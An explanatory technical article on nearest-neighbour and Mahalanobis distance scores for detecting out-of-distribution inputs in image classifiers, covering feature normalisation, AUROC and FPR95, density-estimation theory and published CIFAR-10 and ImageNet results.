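# Nearest-neighbour and coreset distance scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in a network's latent space

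## What the detector is asked to do, and with what data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained machine-learning model does not come from the kind of data the model was trained on. This is useful for image classifiers, for example, because a classifier may have no output for "none of these". CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A neural network trained on it ends in a softmax function, which turns the network's ten final numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Given a photograph of an apple, the network still outputs probabilities for those ten classes and answers with the most probable one.

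The wrong answer often comes with high confidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and averaged its highest class probability over several sets of images. The average was 95% on CIFAR-10's test images, 80% on pictures of house numbers, and 76% on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred different classes.

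Confidence does fall on unfamiliar images, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, had already used this fall to build a simple detector that flags an input when its largest probability is low. For the network of Hein and colleagues, the fall was too small to be of much use. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Hein and colleagues also proved that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input to a network of this common type drives its confidence towards 100%. They point out that the theorem does not directly cover real images, because pixel values have an upper limit. Still, it is a reason to look for a warning signal outside the final probabilities, and distance-based detectors use an earlier layer of the network.

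### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) could find no formal definition of OOD data even in the seminal papers, so they supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for OOD detectors. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability sits in a region of input-label pairs where the training distribution has practically none. A picture of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals because the pair "this picture, car" has zero density under the dataset's distribution.

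Benchmarks mostly apply a simpler test: an input is OOD if its true label is absent from the training labels. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore still ID for a network trained to recognise dogs, even though blurred photographs have a different distribution from sharp ones. Researchers call a change of class *semantic shift*, and a change of appearance that does not change the class *covariate shift*. This distinction is a particular problem for distance scores, because anything that moves an input away from the stored data raises its score, whether or not the class has changed.

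OOD inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (also photographs of objects) in the near group, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in the far group. They first removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR.

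The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD datasets does not follow a consistent principle. An earlier version of the suite, *OpenOOD* (2022), counts pictures of clothing as near-OOD for handwritten digits because the two datasets share a background style. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues stopped using meaning as the criterion and sorted the OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect on ImageNet is therefore partly true by construction.

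### From an image to a verdict

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The *encoder* is the part of the network up to some chosen layer, usually the second-to-last. Its output is a vector called the input's *representation* (many papers say feature or embedding), and the space of all such vectors is the *latent space*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a network for CIFAR-10 whose representation has 512 numbers.

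1. Run every training image through the encoder and scale each resulting vector to length one.
2. Store the vectors. They form the *reference set*, or memory bank: for CIFAR-10, 50,000 vectors, or 25.6 million numbers. This happens once, after training.
3. Run the new image through the same encoder, with the same scaling.
4. Measure how far the new vector lies from the stored ones. Sun and colleagues take the distance to the k-th nearest of them, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.
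5. Compare that distance with a threshold. Above it, the detector flags the image as OOD.

The threshold can be set without OOD data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes one way, which is to compute the same k-th-neighbour distance for every vector in the reference set, sort the distances from small to large, and take the one at position n(1 − α). Here n is the number of vectors and α is the tolerable share of false alarms (ID inputs that the detector flags). With 50,000 vectors and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 47,500th distance.

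*ReMaD* (2026), a paper on adapting trained classifiers to new domains, criticises the method because comparing an input with individual stored samples can require a lot of computation for large datasets. Sun and colleagues were less concerned about this and pointed to search software that finds neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds. Another option is to store only a coreset, a small subset chosen to represent the full set of samples.

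Every version of the method assumes that OOD inputs land farther from the stored vectors than ID inputs do. Sun and colleagues explicitly present this as an assumption, and it should still be treated as one, because ordinary classifier training pushes the encoder to separate the known classes from each other, and where it places inputs from a new class is only a by-product.

Distances in the latent space can sometimes hint at a problem that the predicted label does not show. In an experiment from *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3. In the latent space, however, the 8 lay closer to the 2s than to the 3s, and none of the retrieved neighbours matched it well.

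A distance score can also miss out-of-distribution inputs whose features lie close to those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features landed among those of the cats. A distance score ranked a random dog as more suspect than a random ID image 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is a severe test, because training on only three classes does little to make a network learn what separates a dog from a cat. But Li and colleagues object more generally that the detector measures whether an input's features are unusual, when the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. A rare but legitimate ID input can also land far from all the stored features and set off a false alarm.

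### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

People often describe distance-based detectors as unsupervised. The word can mean that the detector uses no examples of OOD data, or that it uses no class labels. Many detectors use class labels but no OOD examples.

Sun and colleagues trained their nearest-neighbour detector without outliers and set its threshold using only in-distribution data. The distance calculation uses no labels, but the encoder learned from them. They trained the encoder in two ways, with the usual classification loss and with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in the latent space. Both methods require labels for all 50,000 training images.

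A detector that uses no labels needs an encoder trained without them. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) describes a 2021 detector that trains its encoder with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, and then measures the distance between the test representation and the training ones. Neither step uses labels, which saves the cost of labelling. The risk is that the encoder may carry no information about the classes that define ID and OOD, a failure Yang and colleagues call label blindness.

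Methods also differ in how much they use OOD examples. Some train on OOD images outright. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, left the network unchanged, but they held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, tuned two parameters of their detector on these, and tested on the rest of the same dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant, but a detector in use has no advance sample of the OOD inputs it will meet. Zhang and colleagues allow OOD images for tuning only if their classes don't occur in the OOD test set, which is fairer but still uses OOD examples. Whether a method is unsupervised therefore depends on how its encoder was trained and its parameters were tuned, as well as on how its threshold was set.

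### How to score a detector

Two numbers dominate the literature, AUROC and FPR95. Ten made-up distances are enough to compute both:

| Inputs | Distance to the reference set |
|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.52 |
| Five OOD inputs | 0.27, 0.48, 0.60, 0.71, 0.88 |

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspect score than a random ID input. The table allows 25 such pairs. The OOD input at 0.27 exceeds two of the ID inputs, the one at 0.48 exceeds four, and the other three exceed all five. That makes 21 pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 84%. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability just described.)

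Unlike AUROC, FPR95 requires a threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, so the threshold goes just above 0.52. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs at 0.27 and 0.48, so FPR95 is 40%.

The same detector thus has an AUROC of 84% but accepts two in five OOD inputs when measured by FPR95. Hendrycks and Gimpel rate an AUROC between 80% and 90% as "good" on a rough scale they call "debatable". The same gap appears in real results, such as the digit experiment above, for which *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* reports an AUROC of 89.20% and an FPR95 of 44.26%.

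FPR95 is also sensitive to the highest-scoring ID inputs, because they set the threshold. Changing the 0.52 in the table to 0.90 lowers AUROC from 84% to 72% and raises FPR95 from 40% to 100%. In a real test set with thousands of ID images, a single image can't have this effect, but the highest-scoring 5% can. Neither metric accounts for how common OOD inputs are, although their frequency matters a good deal once the detector is in use.

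FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, usually measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses, although most people would take a false positive to be a false alarm. Liang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) all call ID inputs the positives, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepted as ID. A low FPR95 therefore means few missed OOD inputs, with false alarms fixed at 5% of ID inputs.

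Zhang and colleagues instead define OOD inputs as the positives, so the measure becomes the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the ten distances above, this gives 60% rather than 40%. AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed, so it is easier to compare across papers.

### From raw data to learned features

The idea of finding unusual cases by distance is much older than the networks it is now applied to. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace the interest in anomalies to a 1969 definition of an outlier as something that deviates "markedly" from the rest of its sample. They note that someone must then define deviation and decide how much of it counts as marked.

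Statisticians usually looked for outliers by fitting a standard distribution and testing against it. Knorr (1997) objected that in data mining the distribution is almost always unknown, and that fitting one to a large dataset takes considerable computation. The University of British Columbia's *Distance-Based Outliers* page avoids this by defining an outlier as an object for which at least a fraction p of the dataset lies farther away than D, with p and D chosen by the user. The group tried this definition on the performance statistics of ice hockey players. Computation was still the main obstacle, and in *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets* (1998), Knorr and Ng wrote that existing methods could deal efficiently with only two attributes of a large dataset. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000) dropped the fixed radius, ranked every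 point by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and declared the top n to be outliers.

That ranking already used the score that Sun and colleagues would later adopt. However, the data miners looked for outliers within a dataset, whereas an OOD detector compares new inputs with stored ID data. The data miners also measured distance on the raw attributes, which works poorly for images because two pictures can be close pixel by pixel and still show quite different things. Salehi and colleagues point out that such a pair may lie far apart in a learned representation.

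Detectors for neural networks moved to learned features in stages. An influential 2018 method summarised each class by its mean representation and measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean, which scales distance by the data's spread along each direction. Sun and colleagues went back to individual neighbours in 2022 because a test rejected normality for the representations of each class, which is much the same reason Knorr had given. They presented their work as the first to show that nearest neighbours are effective for OOD detection. That claim is a little too strong, because a 2020 method in the survey's table already used similarity to the nearest training sample as part of its score. They also found that the plain nearest-neighbour distance did not perform well on a standard classifier's features.

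## The k-nearest-neighbour distance score

Later papers that use a nearest-neighbour detector as a baseline mostly take it from Sun and colleagues. In symbols, the procedure is short. Let φ(x) stand for the representation of an input x at the second-to-last (penultimate) layer, and ‖φ(x)‖ for its length, or *norm*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The reference set is z₁, …, zₙ. The detector first scales the new representation to length one, like the stored ones:

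z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖.

It then computes the Euclidean distances ‖z − zᵢ‖ and takes the k-th smallest as the k-NN score, rₖ(z). Sun and colleagues typically set the threshold so that 95% of ID data pass.

Papers often negate the distance so that a higher score means a more familiar input. This only reverses the ranking.

Bahri, Jiang and colleagues' *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) is a closer forerunner of the idea than the 2020 method in Salehi and colleagues' survey. A year before Sun and colleagues' paper, they scored inputs by the distance to the k-th nearest training representation. They computed this distance at several layers, divided each by its average value on ID data, and took the mean. They also trained the network with label smoothing, which mixes each correct label with a small share of all the others and draws images of the same class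 closer together in the latent space. However, they did not scale their vectors to length one, a step that matters a great deal.

### Distance and angle

The squared distance between any two vectors u and v is

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 ‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos(u, v),

where cos(u, v) is their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If both have length one, this becomes

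‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

After normalisation, the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them. Vectors at right angles are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and the largest possible distance is 2. Sun and colleagues mostly used ResNets, a type of image network whose penultimate-layer entries are never negative. The angle between two representations therefore cannot exceed a right angle, so every score falls between 0 and √2.

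Sorting the stored vectors by increasing distance gives the same order as sorting them by decreasing cosine similarity. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the method as a nearest-neighbour search in cosine space, and *MahaVar* (2026) defines the score as one minus the cosine similarity to the k-th neighbour. The distance and cosine scores flag the same inputs when their thresholds correspond.

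### Why the norm has to go

Suppose that all the stored vectors have norm 10, and compare two new inputs without normalising anything:

| | ID input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 10 | 4 |
| Cosine similarity to nearest stored vector | 0.3 | 0 |
| Distance before normalising | √(100 + 100 − 60) = 11.8 | √(100 + 16 − 0) = 10.8 |
| Distance after normalising | √(2 − 0.6) = 1.18 | √(2 − 0) = 1.41 |

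The OOD input's vector is at right angles to its neighbour's, so their cosine similarity is zero. The OOD input is still closer to its neighbour than the ID input is, because its vector is short. A short vector lies near the origin, and no stored vector is much more than 10 away from there. Normalising the vectors removes the effect of length, and the ID input then has the smaller distance.

*GEODE* (2026) uses the same arithmetic in a proof. When an OOD vector is at right angles to the ID vectors, the squared distance between them is the sum of their squared norms, so it carries no information about direction. *GEODE* uses this to explain why k-NN had an AUROC of only 14.38% after a method called PFS had pushed most of the OOD features' energy into directions that the classifier's output layer ignores. This explanation is incomplete. Detection would be perfect if all OOD inputs were equally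 far away and farther than the ID inputs, but an AUROC of 14% means that the OOD inputs were usually closer. Short OOD vectors could cause this, as in the table.

Sun and colleagues found that normalisation lowered FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points, to 38.47%, on a network trained on ImageNet with supervised contrastive learning. Without it, the detector must have accepted about 99.5% of OOD inputs, more than the 95% that a detector guessing at random would accept. They also plotted the norms and found, as others had before them, that ID images tend to have larger norms than OOD images. Two ID vectors can therefore be far apart even when the angle between them is fairly small.

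*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes the longer vectors of familiar images to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The network computes each class score by multiplying the representation with a set of weights, so a longer representation gives larger scores and a more confident answer, and training rewards confidence on the training images. This makes sense for ordinary classifiers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the network on which normalisation gained 61 points was not trained with cross-entropy.

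Müller and Hein write that the pattern does "not hold generally" and that the evidence for it came mostly from simple networks with strong over-training. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, using the norm alone as a detector gave a mean AUROC of 0.500, which is no better than guessing.

Normalisation can still help when the norm has no consistent relation to OOD status, because the norm then only adds noise to the distance. In one strong ImageNet model, Müller and Hein found that norms varied widely both between and within classes. The Mahalanobis detector gave high scores to long vectors and low scores to short ones, whether they were ID or OOD. This helps explain why such detectors often miss black or single-colour images, which should be easy to detect. These images contain little variation and often produce only small activations, which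 result in short vectors. Normalising the vectors first consistently improved the Mahalanobis distance across 44 ImageNet models.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) similarly reports that normalisation strongly improved results on far-OOD data for a detector that learns the density of the features with a second network. It gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat that looks OOD only because its feature vector is unusually long.

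Scaling every vector to length one also discards any useful information in the norm. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) instead adjusts the norms by an amount chosen from ID data and keeps the directions fixed. This did better than fixed normalisations in most settings, but the tests were on Mahalanobis-style detectors, and the gain may not carry over to nearest neighbours.

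Bahri and colleagues' results are consistent with the problem of short vectors. Their detector, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, had an AUROC of 38%, well below chance. Sun and colleagues report 95.48% for the same pair of datasets with an ordinary classifier. But Bahri and colleagues used a much smaller network and trained it for only ten epochs (passes through the training data), so we can't attribute the whole difference to normalisation.

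### From distance to density

Sun and colleagues justify the score as an estimate of density, meaning how closely the ID representations are packed around a point. Their derivation uses the smallest ball around z that contains k stored vectors. This ball has radius rₖ(z) and holds a share k/n of the stored data.

The next step is to divide this share by the size of the region. Normalised vectors with m entries all lie on the surface of a sphere, and that surface has m − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of the Earth has two. A small patch of radius r on it has a size of about c · r^(m−1), where c is a constant. The estimated density is therefore

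p̂(z) = k / (n · c · rₖ(z)^(m−1)).

For a given detector, k, n, c and m are fixed, so the estimated density depends only on rₖ(z) and falls as rₖ(z) grows. Flagging inputs whose distance is above a threshold is therefore the same as flagging inputs whose estimated density is below a corresponding threshold, so there is no need to calculate the density.

The density values would be hard to use. The CIFAR-10 network has m = 512, so the exponent is 511, and increasing the distance by 1% lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 160.

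How good is the estimate? Sun and colleagues give a rate for its average error, which shrinks with

(k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + √(1/k),

and cite Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, for the proof. With their CIFAR-10 settings of k = 50 and n = 50,000, the second term is 0.14, but the first is 0.987. It started at 1, so fifty thousand images have barely reduced it. The formula leaves out constants, and real representations may occupy far fewer than 511 dimensions, so these numbers aren't an estimate of the actual error. They do mean that the convergence result offers little reassurance at this sample size.

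In their abstract, Zhao and Lai also describe a limitation for densities that stay above some minimum inside a bounded region and are zero outside it. If the boundary is unknown, the average error still converges to zero, but the largest error does not. The large errors occur near the boundary, where the ball around a point is partly empty. This is also where inputs are hardest to classify as in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

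### What Theorem 6.1 guarantees

Theorem 6.1 in Sun and colleagues' paper proves a much narrower result than the paper's main theoretical claim, which is that the k-NN detector can reject the same inputs as the best possible classifier.

The theorem assumes that a share ε of the test inputs are OOD. It also assumes that their representations are spread evenly, with a constant density q₀, over every part of the latent space where the estimated ID density is below some cutoff t, and that there are none anywhere else. A Bayes rule then uses these densities to estimate the probability that an input is ID, and accepts the input if this probability is at least β. According to the theorem, if

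t = βεq₀ / ((1 − β)(1 − ε)),

the Bayes rule accepts exactly those inputs for which

rₖ(z) ≤ [(1 − β)(1 − ε)k / (βε · c · n · q₀)]^(1/(m−1)).

This looks forbidding, but the proof needs only two cases. By Bayes' theorem, the estimated probability that an input is ID is

(1 − ε)p̂(z) / ((1 − ε)p̂(z) + εq̂(z)),

where q̂(z) is the assumed OOD density at that point.

- Where p̂(z) is at or above the cutoff t, there are no OOD inputs by assumption. So q̂(z) = 0, the probability is 1, and the Bayes rule accepts.
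- Where p̂(z) is below t, q̂(z) = q₀. Putting p̂(z) = t into the formula would give a probability of exactly β, so any smaller density gives less than β, and the Bayes rule rejects.

The Bayes rule therefore accepts an input exactly when p̂(z) ≥ t. Replacing p̂(z) with k/(n · c · rₖ^(m−1)) gives the limit on distance. For example, if 10% of inputs are OOD and β is one half, t is q₀/9, so the detector accepts an input when its estimated ID density is at least a ninth of the OOD density.

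The algebra is correct, but the theorem's assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. If OOD inputs occur everywhere that ID data are sparse, and nowhere else, then the best policy is obviously to reject any input that falls where ID data are sparse. Sun and colleagues say in the proof that the cutoff is "chosen to satisfy the theorem". The densities on both sides are also estimates, so the theorem shows only that two rules built on the same estimate agree, which would be true even if the estimate were poor.

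The assumption about OOD data is the more serious problem in practice. Real OOD inputs come from particular sources, and their representations can cluster where the ID data are dense, as the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment did. The theorem assumes this does not happen, so it provides no guarantee for any particular kind of OOD input. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed average performance with no knowledge of the OOD data. No one uses the formula to set a threshold, because ε and q₀ are unknown.

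Bahri and colleagues prove a more substantial result for OOD inputs, which they define as inputs where the true ID density is exactly zero. Assuming that the density changes smoothly, they give a threshold that, with probability 1 − δ, catches every such input and mistakenly flags ID inputs only where the density is low. A second theorem, on ranking, shows that if the density at one point exceeds that at another by a sufficient margin, the first point will have the smaller k-NN distance. The required margin shrinks to zero as n and k grow, provided that k grows more slowly than n but not too slowly.

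Unfortunately, both theorems require

k ≥ 256 · (log(2/δ))² · d · log n,

where d is the number of dimensions. With 50,000 stored vectors and δ = 0.05, even a two-dimensional representation would need a k of about 75,000, which is more than the number of vectors available. A representation with 512 dimensions would need about 19 million. In their experiments, Bahri and colleagues used k = 1. So the theorems describe what happens in the limit of enormous datasets and do not cover any detector in this section. They also say nothing about an OOD input whose representation lands among the ID data.

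### The experiments of 2022

The case for the method therefore has to rest on measurements. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues tested both of their ResNet-18 networks, the one trained with cross-entropy and the contrastive one, on five OOD datasets. Their main comparison was with the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, so lower is better:

| OOD dataset | k-NN, cross-entropy | Mahalanobis, cross-entropy | k-NN, contrastive | Mahalanobis, contrastive |
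|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 27.97 | 9.24 | 2.42 | 1.51 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 18.50 | 67.73 | 1.78 | 6.09 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 24.68 | 6.02 | 20.06 | 33.60 |
| Textures | 26.74 | 23.21 | 8.09 | 12.98 |
| Places | 47.84 | 83.50 | 23.02 | 28.41 |
| **Average** | **29.15** | **37.94** | **11.07** | **16.52** |

k-NN has the better average in both cases. With the cross-entropy network, the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five datasets, but its average was worse because it did extremely badly on the other two. k-NN never did that badly on any dataset. For someone who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect, this consistency probably matters more than the difference in averages.

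The contrastive network allows a fairer comparison between neighbours and class means. According to Müller and Hein, the Mahalanobis method used on that network takes normalised features, as k-NN does, while the standard version for ordinary classifiers does not. Some of k-NN's lead on the cross-entropy network may therefore come from normalisation rather than from using neighbours. On the contrastive network, k-NN still performed better on four of the five datasets.

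Sun and colleagues trained the contrastive network for 500 epochs and the other for only 100, so part of the drop from 29.15% to 11.07% may come from longer training rather than from contrastive training.

These OOD datasets are also fairly easy to detect. When Sun and colleagues tested the contrastive network on near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, k-NN still accepted 38.83% of them as in-distribution, though this was better than the 45.50% for Mahalanobis.

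ImageNet is a harder test, with a thousand classes and over a million training images. Sun and colleagues used a larger network, a ResNet-50, whose representations have 2,048 entries, and four OOD datasets. In the next table, "largest probability" is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline and ODIN is the method of Liang and colleagues, both applied to the ordinary classifier:

| OOD dataset | Largest probability | ODIN | k-NN, cross-entropy | k-NN, contrastive | Mahalanobis, contrastive |
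|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 54.99 | 47.66 | 59.77 | 30.18 | 57.16 |
| SUN (scenes) | 70.83 | 60.15 | 68.88 | 48.99 | 78.23 |
| Places | 73.99 | 67.89 | 78.15 | 59.15 | 81.19 |
| Textures | 68.00 | 50.23 | 10.90 | 15.55 | 36.37 |
| **Average** | **66.95** | **56.48** | **54.68** | **38.47** | **63.24** |

On the contrastive network, k-NN beats the Mahalanobis distance on every dataset, by almost 25 points on average. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes and more complex data, which make it less plausible that each class is normally distributed around its mean.

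The result for the ordinary classifier is much weaker than its average suggests. Its FPR95 of 54.68% is the best among the methods that Sun and colleagues tested on this network, but the advantage comes entirely from Textures. Without Textures, the average FPR95 is 68.9% for k-NN, compared with 58.6% for ODIN and 66.6% for the largest probability. On iNaturalist and Places, k-NN did worse than the largest probability. Even with Textures included, its average AUROC was below ODIN's, at 84.37% against 85.41%. On this evidence, there was little reason to switch to k-NN for an off-the-shelf ImageNet classifier, unless texture images were a particular concern.

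Sun and colleagues also report that the contrastive version beats the best baseline, ODIN on the ordinary classifier, by 18 points, but this comparison changes the network as well as the detector. It also omits two strong competitors, ReAct and DICE. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and DICE keeps only the weights that contribute most to each class. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, reports that with an ordinary classifier they reached an average FPR95 of 31.43% and 34.75% on the same four datasets, both better than the 38.47% for k-NN with contrastive training. The omission is a little odd because Sun had helped to develop both methods and the k-NN paper uses ReAct elsewhere. Capping the activations before measuring distances lowered FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45%.

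The advantage over the Mahalanobis distance did hold on other networks. With a vision transformer, a different type of image network, k-NN had a lower FPR95 on all four ImageNet test sets, for example 7.30% against 17.56% on iNaturalist. Sun and colleagues also ran five older outlier detectors on the contrastive CIFAR-10 features. The best of them had an average FPR95 of 37.26%, more than three times that of k-NN.

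Searching the full set of ImageNet vectors increased the time per image from about 7 to about 10 milliseconds. Searching a random 1% of the vectors gave nearly the same accuracy with no measurable increase in time.

### Choosing k

A small k makes the score depend on very few stored vectors. With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled training image can give an OOD input a low score if it lies close to that input in the latent space. With k = 50, that would take fifty such images. But a large k can give high scores to rare but legitimate inputs. If the training set contains only thirty pictures of an unusual dog breed, the fiftieth neighbour of a new picture of that breed has to come from another group, so the new picture may get a high score even though it closely matches those thirty.

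Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and selected one for each dataset with an existing validation procedure: 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so k is 1% of a class and the score describes a small neighbourhood. For CIFAR-100, k is 40% of a class. For ImageNet, k is about as large as a whole class, so the score measures how far from the new input one must go to include a class's worth of images.

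The best k also depends on how many vectors are stored. On ImageNet it was 1,000 with the full reference set and 10 with a random 1% of it. This fits the density formula, where k appears only as the fraction k/n.

Other researchers have chosen different values of k. Bahri and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily but only slightly as k increased, and recommend k = 1, which also makes the search faster. *MahaVar* stores 1% of the training set, or 500 vectors, and uses k = 3 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1 for CIFAR-100. Scaling down the values from Sun and colleagues in proportion would give roughly 1 and 2, so the two papers use the larger k for different datasets. *MOOD* runs the detector with both k = 20 and k = 50. There seems to be no universal value, and a k copied from another paper should at least be adjusted to the size of the reference set.

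The score can be either the k-th smallest distance or the average of the k smallest, and the two can rank inputs differently. Suppose k = 3, and one input has neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, while another has all three at 0.5. The first input is more suspect by the k-th distance (0.9 against 0.5), but the second is more suspect by the average (0.50 against 0.43). Sun and colleagues found that both scores performed about equally well on ImageNet when each had its own best k. They preferred the k-th distance because the density formula applies to it directly.

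Many later papers nevertheless average the distances to the k nearest neighbours and call the score KNN. *MOOD* does this on normalised vectors. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) also averages, and treats cosine distance as equivalent to Euclidean distance on normalised features. This is exactly true for the k-th neighbour but only approximately true for an average, because cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance and so gives more weight to the farthest of the k neighbours.

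These differences are minor compared with leaving out normalisation. *DAVIS* (2026) describes its KNN baseline as the average distance between raw feature vectors, without normalisation. If the code matches this description, the baseline resembles the version Sun and colleagues found to be worse than guessing more than it resembles the one they recommended. It is therefore worth checking the exact formula behind a poor "KNN" score before drawing conclusions about nearest neighbours.

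## Other measures of similarity to the stored representations

In the k-NN score, a distance of 0.5 counts the same in every direction of the latent space, and the same near a tight cluster of stored vectors as near a loose one. But representations may vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and some groups of images are more varied than others. Other scores try to account for these differences, usually by adding an assumption about the data.

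### Mahalanobis distance

The best-known alternative to k-NN stores no individual vectors. It summarises each class c by the mean μ_c of its training representations, and it summarises the spread around these means with a single covariance matrix Σ, which all classes share. The distance from a new input x to a class is

D_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and the score is the smallest D_c(x) over all classes. (Strictly, this is the squared distance, but squaring does not change the ranking.)

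Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales distance along each direction by the data's spread in that direction. Suppose representations had only two entries, uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. An input 2 units from the mean along the first entry has D = (2/2)² = 1. An input 2 units from the mean along the second has D = (2/0.5)² = 16, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is the same.

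The summary is also compact. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the means and the covariance matrix contain about 6 million numbers, compared with more than two billion for the full reference set. However, the detector needs class labels to compute the means, and a mean can represent its class poorly. If one class contained cars photographed from the front and from the side, and these formed two separate clumps, the mean would lie in the empty space between them. An OOD input near that mean would get a score near zero, while k-NN would find no close neighbour.

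The method formally assumes that each class's representations follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Sun and colleagues had reported that a statistical test rejects normality, but with enough data such a test rejects it even when the deviations are harmless. Müller and Hein instead examined the size of the deviations and whether they hurt detection.

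Vectors drawn from a normal distribution in many dimensions usually have similar lengths. If a vector has 1,024 independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance 1, its length is almost always between 30 and 34, because large and small entries average out. Müller and Hein fitted Gaussians to the features of SwinV2, the strong ImageNet model whose feature norms vary widely, and found that lengths simulated from these Gaussians varied far less than the real ones. Large deviations from the class means were also much more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

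The classes did not share a covariance either. On a measure that is zero when they do, SwinV2 scored 0.26, while a vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe scored 0.05. The model with the better fit also had better detection. On NINCO, an OOD test set cleaned of ID images, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 31.3% with the vision transformer and 58.2% with SwinV2, even though SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier.

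Mahalanobis++ normalises the vectors before computing the Mahalanobis distance, which lowered SwinV2's covariance measure to 0.12 and its FPR95 on NINCO to 31.3%. Normalised vectors lie on a sphere, so they can't be exactly Gaussian, but they fit the Gaussian assumption better than the unnormalised vectors do.

An older repair, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training data regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to it. Variation that all images share then largely cancels out. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent over 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets:

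| Score | Original features | Length-one features |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| k-NN | – | 48.9 |

Normalisation made the Mahalanobis distance worse on three of the 44 models. Two of these were vision transformers trained with augreg, whose features already fitted the Gaussian model well. With SwinV2, the original distance wrongly accepted at least a tenth of the images in ten of 17 simple synthetic test sets, such as noise, while the normalised version, Mahalanobis++, did so in none.

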